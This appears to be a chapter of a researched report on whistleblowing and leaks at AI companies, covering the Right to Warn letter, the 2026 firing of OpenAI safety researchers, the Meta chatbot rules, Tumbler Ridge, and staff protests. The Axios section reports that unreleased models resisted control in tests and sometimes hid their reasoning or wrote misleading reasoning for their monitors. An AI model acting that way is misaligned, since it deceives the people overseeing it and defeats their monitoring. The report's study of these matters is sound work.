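On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter whose signatories complained that whistleblower law did not cover the risks they feared. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the full text, which asked companies to commit to four principles:

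- They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- They will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
- They will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
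- They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

By the time the letter came out, OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other processes have failed and then release material the company considers confidential. But the signatories agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. The EU's Whistleblower Directive sets out a similar order of steps.

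The letter contained very little about what the signatories had seen, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for this. The criticism is fair, since readers could not judge how serious the dangers were, but giving specific examples could have put the signatories in breach of contract.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive SEC whistleblower rewards. In successful cases with penalties above $1 million, these rewards are 10% to 30% of the penalties, so waiving them removes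 a strong reason to report.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It bars anyone, including private companies, from impeding a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement for that purpose, or threatening to, breaks the rule. Private companies can breach securities law too, because they sell securities to investors and often to their own staff, and commit fraud if they lie to the buyers. The wording of an agreement can be enough to break the rule. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards, even though the agreements expressly allowed them to file complaints and the SEC knew of nobody whom the clause had stopped.

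OpenAI said at the time that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not normally confirm whether it is investigating a company, and it doesn't appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the deterrent effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

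Rule 21F-17 would not help most people with a safety concern, because it protects only communication with the SEC about possible breaches of securities law, not disclosures to a journalist or a safety institute. An employee who knows that a model is dangerous can rely on the rule if the company has told investors otherwise.

### Tracing leaks, and the 2024 dismissals

A company can also make leaking harder. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun restricting sensitive projects to staff with specific clearance. This protects secrets but leaves fewer people able to notice a problem.

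When information leaks, the company can look for the source. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarised a February 2026 report by The Information about how OpenAI does this. Its security team pastes a news article into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and emails. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published facts and lists who had access to them. The Information relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone. It could only identify suspects, because it can't distinguish the leaker from others with access to the same document. Staff who know about the tool may still avoid writing down a concern that might later appear in the press.

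OpenAI's first well-known firings over alleged leaks came in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the team working to control superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also worked on safety. The reporters did not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later gave a detailed account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *OpenAI #8*. The official reason for his dismissal was a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–28, a date he said the company had already made public. He thought the real reason was a memo warning the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other states from stealing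 its secrets. OpenAI told The New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns, and that it disagreed with many of his claims. Izmailov has not given a comparable public account.

### The October 2026 dismissals

The dispute over Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, also began with a suspected leak. It concerned the monitoring of models' reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to catch misbehaviour, but newer designs may let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential 2025 paper on keeping this reasoning visible.

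The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reconstructed what happened. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the less visible designs. Balesni wrote a similar one and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets. Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt also worked on that investigation.

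On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, Balesni says, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. Greenblatt denies having been the source.

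The three researchers each describe a different reason for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang told the Journal that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

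In the letter they posted on 8 October, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to keep discussion open between its researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the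 Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, that using it was only part of the reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three shared or did. It may have evidence that it can't reveal without exposing secrets or a former employee's private affairs. Disappearing messages also hinder investigators, who cannot check what they contained, although Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But OpenAI's public explanation is too vague to test, and two of the three had helped with an investigation that badly embarrassed the company. The evidence does not show which motive was decisive, and both could have played a part.

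If any of them sued and showed that a protected disclosure had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to justify its decision in court. Their talks with METR or Greenblatt would probably not count as protected disclosures. Balesni's warnings to a board member and an executive might count, if he had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. It is not publicly known whether any of the three intends to sue.

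### What changed inside OpenAI

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had replied that testing needed to move fast so the models could ship on time. The letter had no legal force, so OpenAI could decline to answer.

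On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its safety work from inside. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic, which planned to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, recounts that the fired researchers called the new terms a retreat from that promise. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack, and Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

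One term requires Apollo's team to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts the team and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But employees without that approval can't raise concerns with Apollo confidentially.

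Anthropic set different limits. Under its agreement with METR, it tells staff to share information freely except in categories, such as model designs, that it considers especially likely to leak, so employees can at least tell which subjects are off limits.

### Subpoenas to critics

People outside a company have signed no contract with it, but a lawsuit can force them to hand over documents. Federal court rules let either side subpoena people outside the case who may have relevant evidence. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought over its plans to become a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, at least seven by NBC News' count.

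One was Encode, a three-person group that had worked on SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. He called this intimidation over the bill. Kwon replied that Encode had chosen to involve itself in the case and that OpenAI had good reason to ask whether Musk was behind its critics.

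Asking who funds an opponent's supporters is normal in litigation. It is harder to see how messages about a state bill would reveal Musk's influence. A demand for conversations with former employees could also expose people who had spoken in confidence. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that he might be risking his career by doing so.

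A judge can cancel or narrow a subpoena that is irrelevant or too burdensome. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California held, in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, that the First Amendment partly protects a campaign's internal communications. But a small group still has to pay a lawyer to make those arguments. A court may therefore one day read messages that people send to campaigners.

### The case for secrecy

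Companies have good reasons to worry about theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. In late September 2026, around the time it was investigating the three researchers, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding it inside a television, according to ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office*. OpenAI said it had no evidence that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data. No public evidence connects his case with the dismissals, but the case helps explain why the security team was wary.

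Researchers criticise a plan more frankly if they expect the discussion to stay private, and managers who fear leaks invite fewer people to meetings. Strict secrecy rules can therefore protect internal dissent, unless staff are unsure what they may discuss, in which case the safest choice is to talk to nobody.

The Astra leak shows how hard it can be to separate a safety concern from a trade secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article "confused", but he also worried that it might start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Such a race would be a serious harm, but the public also had a strong interest in knowing that one of the most capable models had become harder to supervise. A company could always cite the risk of such a race to withhold that kind of fact.

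Security does not justify everything the companies have restricted. OpenAI's non-disparagement clause covered criticism based on public facts, which reveals no secrets. Some employees who spoke up were trying to protect the same secrets that the company accused others of endangering. Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. Staff had made similar complaints since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, because anyone with access to the company's main code store could see technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls.

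It is harder to measure how much the restrictions discourage other people. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute but well placed to hear from them. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that nobody still at OpenAI had commented publicly on the case. Fear could explain that silence, but so could ordinary discretion about colleagues' dismissals.

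### What courts and statutes allow

Companies may require confidentiality, restrict access to sensitive projects, sue over stolen secrets and search their own systems for the source of a leak. An at-will employer may also dismiss someone for breaking its information rules, even if the breach harmed nobody, as long as the breach is the real reason for the dismissal.

Companies may not use a contract to block a protected report. Section 1102.5 forbids rules that stop employees from reporting violations of the law to the government, and SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects.

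Non-disparagement agreements are lawful in many situations, but California has narrowed them. A separation agreement there cannot stop a former employee from discussing workplace conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful, and the company must give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against severance agreements that broadly bar ordinary employees from speaking. These rules do not clearly protect a former researcher who wants to criticise a lawful but dangerous project.

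The law is less clear about personal phones. California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff for their private messages, but it makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. The employer may use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI could probably have relied on this exception when it asked to see chats with a suspected leaker, but the exception would not justify searching the rest of the phone.

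## What happens when a journalist gets the information?

An employee who contacts a reporter gives up control of the information. The reporter chooses what to check, whom else to call and when to publish, and may decide there is no story. If a story runs, the company usually has to respond publicly within days.

### From a tip to a story

The reporter has to establish that the source works where they claim to and could know what they claim to know. A badge, a payslip or a video call can confirm the employer. Checking what the source could know takes longer, because someone who read a test report knows far more than someone who heard about it from a colleague. OpenAI restricts sensitive projects to cleared staff, so a sincere employee on another team may only be passing on a rumour.

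Documents are better evidence than a source's memory. A reporter can compare the names, dates and formatting with other company papers, and ask a second insider whether they have seen the same text. But a document can expose the person who supplied it. In 2017 the news site The Intercept gave US officials a copy of a secret intelligence report to authenticate. Investigators saw creases suggesting that someone had printed it, found that six people had done so, and discovered that one of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. A court sentenced her to more than five years in prison. Careful reporters now tend to describe a document to a company, or read out short passages, instead of sending it.

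The journalist next looks for independent confirmation from someone who learned the same thing separately. Two people who heard it from the same colleague count as one source. Under its published rules, the Associated Press uses material from anonymous sources only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story and can't be obtained without granting anonymity. The source must be reliable and have direct knowledge, and a manager must know who they are. The agency normally wants more than one such source, but will accept a single authoritative person whose account is detailed enough to leave no doubt.

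Finally, the reporter puts the findings to the company and sets a deadline for comment. The company may confirm them, add missing context or show that they are wrong. It also gets time to prepare a reply, start looking for the leaker, or fix the problem before publication.

### What a reporter can promise

A source should agree on terms with the reporter before saying anything sensitive. "On background" usually means that the reporter may publish the information without naming the source, and "off the record" that the reporter may not publish it at all, but journalists use these phrases differently. A promise of anonymity has some legal force. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed a man to sue two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him, costing him his job.

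Shield laws protect journalists who refuse to identify a source in court. California's constitution prevents judges from holding journalists in contempt for refusing. In 2004, Apple tried to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased product to several websites, and demanded emails from one site's email provider. A California appeals court blocked the demand in 2006 and ruled that the shield also covered online journalists. An AI company trying to identify the source of a story about its model designs would face the same obstacle in a California court.

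The protection is weaker in federal cases. The Supreme Court held in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, and state shield laws do not bind federal prosecutors. Because deliberate theft of trade secrets can be a federal crime, a leak from an AI company could lead to a federal case. In 2005 Judith Miller of The New York Times spent 85 days in jail before she testified about a source. The House passed a federal shield bill, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but it failed in the Senate. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations.

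European law is more favourable to journalists on this point. In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), which also concerned leaked business information, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated a trainee reporter's freedom of expression by ordering him to reveal who had told him about a company's finances.

No shield law stops an employer from investigating its own staff. A company can list everyone who opened a document, as OpenAI reportedly does using its internal version of ChatGPT. Encryption protects messages in transit, but not on a phone that an employee unlocks for the security team. The phone checks at OpenAI that The Wall Street Journal described would have revealed chats with a reporter as easily as chats with a safety researcher.

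A reporter can lower the risk of exposing a source by leaving out details that only a few people know, describing the source vaguely, or waiting until more staff have seen the document. The reporter can't protect the source's job or give legal advice.

### What publication adds to an official report

A newspaper cannot impose fines, sue or demand documents, as a regulator or attorney general can. But officials may take months to act, and in California the public will not normally see a report that an employee makes under SB 53. A published story reaches colleagues who may recognise the problem from their own work, customers who can go elsewhere, and legislators who can ask questions.

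A press report also gives other people something to cite. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about OpenAI's conduct, citing Reuters, Ars Technica, CNBC and The Wall Street Journal in their footnotes. A legislator who has received a private tip can likewise cite a press report to question a company without exposing the person who sent the tip.

### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

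On 14 August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages defining what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, according to the Reuters story, reprinted in Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). They also let the chatbots produce false medical information and arguments that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

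The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. The document made it much harder for Meta to explain that behaviour as a software fault, because its legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent its questions earlier that month, so the most important change came before the story was published.

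Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company declined to release the updated document, so outsiders know that Meta removed the worst rules but not what replaced them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but regretted it, because such documents are some of the best guides to how chatbots will behave.

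Politicians reacted quickly. On 15 August Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and demanded all relevant documents. *Kids Deserve Protection* (2025), published by Hawley's office, announced an investigation into whether Meta's products enabled the exploitation of children and whether the company had misled the public. At a subcommittee hearing in September, parents testified about chatbots and their children. In October Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Lawsuits by bereaved parents were also pushing Congress in this direction, so the response was not due to Reuters alone.

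On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about protecting children. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up* records that the letter followed the Reuters story. It had no legal force, but attorneys general enforce consumer protection law in their states, so the leak of Meta's rules had led to a warning for its competitors as well.

Within weeks Meta announced that its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would direct them to professional help instead. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported that Meta was also limiting teenagers to chatbot characters focused on education and creativity. Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and said more permanent ones would follow.

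### The Wall Street Journal and Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. Ten days later the public learned that OpenAI had known about her for months.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first account of events inside OpenAI. In June 2025, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged their leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

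The Journal attributed the debate to unnamed "people familiar with the matter", but an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed on the record that the company had banned the account and considered telling the police. She said the company had concluded that the account's activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The Journal relied on the anonymous sources for its description of the user's messages, the number of employees involved and what they had urged.

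The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI itself had contacted the police after the attack, and a spokesman, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, called the Journal's headline "somewhat misleading", according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). Clark explained that when OpenAI flagged the account internally, it had not informed the authorities. The headline did not claim otherwise, but a hurried reader could have thought that employees had warned the police.

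Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February. They left disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. On 26 February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter to the minister for AI, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) revealed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI had discovered only after the police released her name. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

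OpenAI made the most important change to its policy on contacting the police before the Journal's reporting. O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its criteria "several months ago", with help from mental health and law enforcement experts. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and under these criteria OpenAI would have reported the account. The reporting and the ministers' response made this change public and secured further commitments. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" before the company notifies the police. The threshold is therefore much the same as before, but OpenAI now accepts less explicit evidence that a user has reached it.

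Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI now refers more people. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 government requests for user data that did not seek the content of conversations, 146 that did, and 28 emergency requests. These figures do not include warnings that OpenAI chose to give.

In March Solomon also asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In late April Altman apologised to the town in a letter, and days later seven families sued.

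The provincial privacy commissioner has moved much more slowly than the press and the ministers. The commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, after the media reports, and did not get it. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI is now challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The ministers got written promises within a week of the Journal's report, while the commissioner was still waiting for documents eight months later. Those promises were voluntary, but if the commissioner wins, OpenAI will have to hand over evidence.

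The reporting also figured in a lawsuit that British Columbia filed against OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. According to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), the province's central claim is that management rejected a recommendation from its own reviewers to contact the RCMP. The province based this claim on the insiders who had spoken to the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn the police, and by November it was asking a judge to dismiss 41 lawsuits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

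The company also wanted to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed. On 3 December the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep them all sealed, partly because media coverage had already made many of them public, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported. She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons. The court is due to unseal the rest on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

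All of this came too late for the victims. There were good reasons not to go to the press in June 2025. A story would have exposed a private user's conversations and might have accused someone who would never have hurt anybody, whereas the police could have looked into it discreetly. When the danger comes from one identifiable person, a journalist is the wrong person to call beforehand, though they can expose a bad decision afterwards.

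### Axios and the unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who feared harm that had not yet happened. They said that recent models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

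Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed early training of one model to improve security. Neither company disputed the central claim in its reply. Anthropic went some way towards accepting it, since a company confident in its internal models would have little reason to warn about them.

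Some people had also expressed the general worry under their own names. In September Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had written on X that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." The July attack on Hugging Face had involved an unreleased OpenAI model. But the more specific claims, such as how many employees had lost confidence, came from unnamed sources.

In the first days after the story, the response consisted mostly of statements. Representative Greg Casar, who had already written to Altman about the three fired researchers, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Members of Congress could question the employees in detail at a hearing,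 and California law would give some protection to those who testified, but they would probably have to give up their anonymity.

### Weak points, and how newsrooms answer them

Readers can't question an anonymous source, so the credibility of an account depends heavily on whether anything else confirms it. Meta authenticated its rules and OpenAI confirmed its decision about Van Rootselaar, but nobody has provided comparable confirmation of what Axios's sources described. The September article in which the magazine Mother Jones quoted conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT had even less support. It did not describe its sources at all, as Narcity's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* noted. British Columbia's attorney general treated the quotations as genuine anyway. Once the court unseals the logs, anyone will be able to check the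 quotations against them, which is rarely possible with a leak.

Newsrooms reply that editors know more than readers do. The New York Times says it uses anonymous sources only for newsworthy and credible information that it can't report any other way. This is a strong argument at AI companies, because confidentiality agreements and the lack of legal protection for talking to the press mean that a rule against anonymity would keep most of this information out of the news. AIWI counted sixteen anonymous insider accounts in the year to February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI, but had documented only six named cases from all years. Inclusion in AIWI's collection does not make an account more certain, because AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate the accounts.

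Sources also choose what to pass on. Employees who lost an argument have more reason to call a reporter than those who won it, and people who think their company's models are safe enough have little reason to call. So the two dozen people in the Axios story can't be taken to represent the thousands who work at the two companies. The Associated Press tries to deal with this by telling readers a source's motive when it is relevant.

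Companies also choose which facts to present. In asking the court to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI's lawyers stressed that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT had dropped from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The provincial government and the school district objected that sealing the account's history would hide more than 29,000 messages. Opening the full record is the best answer to selective quotation from either side, and Dow Jones, which publishes the Journal, had asked the court to do so.

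Journalists can also get technical details wrong. Axios wrote that researchers had historically monitored AI safety by "forcing" models to think out loud, which implies that a model showing less of its reasoning is escaping a safety measure. The Journal, however, reported that OpenAI introduced written reasoning because it made models better at mathematics and coding, and that one researcher called the ability to read their thinking a "happy coincidence". A model that shows less reasoning may be hiding something, or its developers may have changed the design. Both should worry people who rely on reading the reasoning, but only the first is deception. Pachocki's complaint that The Information's article on Astra was "confused" is a similar dispute. Reporters can reduce such disputes by having an independent specialist check the explanation, though the specialist will often lack access to the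 model, and the company may refuse to correct an error if doing so would reveal a secret.

Even a careful report can change as other people repeat it. Axios cited people "familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the two companies. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) attributed the claims to more than two dozen employees. The Journal's February report did not name the OpenAI leaders who had decided against calling the police, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the province's lawsuit included Altman among those who had overruled the safety staff. The province may have other evidence for that. Anyone who cites a leak should check the original report.

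Press attention also fades, often before the company has done what it promised. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*, a public collection, contains 45 reports on Tumbler Ridge, and the largest group dates from late April, when Altman apologised and the families sued. Reporters returned when there was news, and much of it since then has come from the lawsuits. Meta's chatbot rules are harder to follow up because the company has kept the revised version private, so a reporter would need another leak to see it.

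## What can employees achieve by acting together or resigning?

Employees can also put pressure on a company without revealing secrets, by refusing to work on a project or threatening to leave. Threats to quit seldom worry a large employer, but AI companies have sometimes given in to them within days.

### Why managers listen to researchers

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and most learned by doing it at one of a handful of companies. When one of them moves to a rival, the rival gains experience that the old employer loses. Meta has offered some researchers $100 million to switch. Exame's *CEO da Anthropic diz que funcionários permanecem na empresa por 'missão'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told investors in March 2026 that only two of his staff had gone directly to Meta after such approaches, and that he credited the company's mission. He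 had an obvious reason to tell investors this, but if he is right, a company that keeps its staff through a sense of mission could lose them when they stop believing in it.

Managers also worry about losing job candidates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies*, reports that he had been doing this since at least 2024, when he told an audience that after five such messages "the other company gets really sick of it". Nobody has measured the effect independently. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates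 who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

A threat to resign can work only if employees have somewhere else to go and enough of them are willing to leave that the company can't easily replace them. Meeting their demand must also harm the company less than losing them would.

Two things weaken that position. Employees who leave give up their unvested shares, which costs them more as the share price rises. When Anthropic listed, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, Fore reports, though that figure does not show how much had vested. Hiring has also become easier for the leading companies. Anthropic grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 when it filed to go public, according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. A company that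 can recruit on that scale can replace most individual dissenters, though perhaps not the few people in charge of its largest training runs.

In the long run, AI itself may have the largest effect on employees' bargaining power. When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI doing research probably explained most of the acceleration. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend. If AI agents can keep a research programme going, a walkout does less damage. For a while, AI could instead make the few people who direct the agents harder to replace, but that would give bargaining power to a much smaller group.

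### Google in 2018

The best-known early case concerned Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to help, and many of its staff found out only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, and around a dozen people resigned.

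The staff won two concessions. In June Google told them that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms. He did not rule out other military work. The Pentagon carried on with Maven using other contractors, and Google deleted its list of ruled-out uses in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it.

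In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed Google's Project Dragonfly, a search app for China that would hide results the Chinese government censors. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness and a role for staff in ethical reviews. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned over the project, and in November hundreds of his former colleagues signed a public letter asking Google to drop it. In July 2019 a Google vice-president told a Senate committee that the company had ended Dragonfly.

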